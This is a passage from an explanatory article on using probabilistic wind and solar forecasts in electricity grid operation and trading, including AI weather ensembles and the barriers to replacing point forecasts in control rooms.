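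In Colorado, Xcel Energy uses a probabilistic forecast for an even earlier decision. *Using Probabilistic Wind Forecasts for Long-Lead Thermal Unit Dispatch* (Alexander, 2023) describes a grid with 4,100 MW of wind power, a maximum demand of 7,000 MW and few connections to neighbouring states. Its 1,600 MW of coal plants need more than a day's notice. To schedule them, the company uses the P90 wind forecast, which in the wind industry normally means the output that the wind has a 90% chance of exceeding (the 10% quantile). By the newsvendor rule, P90 is the right choice if a missing megawatt costs nine times as much as an unneeded one.

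The savings from such methods are hard to measure in a working control room, so researchers have simulated them. In *Quantifying the value of probabilistic forecasting for power system operation planning*, Wang, Tuohy and colleagues (2023) used probabilistic solar forecasts to set reserves in a detailed model of Southern Company's grid in the southeastern United States. The forecasts lowered operating costs and reduced how often the system ran short of reserves or balancing power.

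*Operational Probabilistic Tools for Solar Uncertainty* (Tuohy, 2022) gives a more cautious account of the wider project, which also simulated grids in Hawaii and the Carolinas. In the Carolinas, the new methods reduced shortages but could raise costs. On one day in Hawaii, they increased reserves and still lowered costs. This can happen when extra reserve prevents an expensive emergency. For example, if the extra reserve costs $2,000 and removes a 10% chance of spending $50,000, it saves a net $3,000 on average.

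Tuohy reports that savings from probabilistic forecasts could reach millions of dollars but were typically a small fraction of total costs. One reason is that the best existing methods already vary reserves with the conditions, based on past forecast errors, and so use much of the information that a probabilistic forecast would add. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, also found savings and better reliability in simulations based on the Texas grid. All of these results depend on how cautious the existing reserve rule was. An operator with a fixed margin has more to gain than one that already adjusts it every hour.

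### AI weather ensembles

To make a probabilistic weather forecast, meteorologists run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. Conventional ensembles need a supercomputer, but a trained AI model can produce each member in minutes on far less hardware. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI ensemble operationally since July 2025, alongside its conventional one.

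Ensembles that take less computing should also help traders who want only a point forecast. Below its maximum, a turbine's output rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed. Suppose half the members predict 6 metres per second and half predict 10. Averaging the wind speeds first gives 8 metres per second and a relative output of 8³, or 512. Converting each member to power before averaging gives (6³ + 10³)/2, or 608. The second estimate is 19% higher, and it is the correct mean output if the members are equally likely.

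Each member is also a complete weather map, so an ensemble can supply the system-wide scenarios that scenario-based market clearing needs.

An ensemble still needs work before it becomes a power forecast. The European AI model produces output in six-hour steps, while electricity trades in quarter-hours, so forecasters have to estimate the values in between. They also have to check the ensemble's calibration.

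### Why control rooms still use point forecasts

*ProPower* (2024), which presents a research tool for simulating power systems, describes decisions in the sector as still based mainly on point forecasts. The main obstacle to moving beyond them is no longer a lack of alternatives, since conventional weather ensembles existed long before AI made them easier to produce. Companies and operators hesitate to change established procedures.

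Existing procedures often cannot take a probability distribution as an input. An auction accepts a quantity at a price, and a power station needs an instruction to start or stay off. Someone has to turn the probabilities into a bid or an instruction and agree in advance how much risk is acceptable. Browell, Dent and colleagues argue in *Utilisation of probabilistic energy forecasts in power system operation* that probabilistic forecasts have to fit an operator's other processes, as well as policy and regulation. For instance, an operator that ran a plant all day without needing it may have to justify the expense to a regulator who knows only what happened.

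Standard regression assumes that the size of the errors is unrelated to the conditions used to make the forecast. *Quantifying uncertainty in forecasts* (2026), from Norway's grid operator Statnett, reports that the operator's data on balancing energy violate most of the usual assumptions. A fixed margin around such a forecast would be too wide in some conditions and too narrow in others. A more flexible method also has more parts that can go wrong, as the Californian record shows.

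Traders may have less to gain than operators. Under single pricing, a small seller's most profitable bid depends on the expected price spread, and intraday trading lets an owner correct many errors before they become expensive. IEA Wind's *Value of forecasting*, a page from an international research programme, says the value of forecasts depends on the country and market. A saving in Colorado, where the grid has few outside connections, is therefore weak evidence that the same method would be worth paying for in Germany.

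More published results would help, but *ProPower* also reports that companies and operators are reluctant to release their findings, which is partly why its developers built their own simulation.
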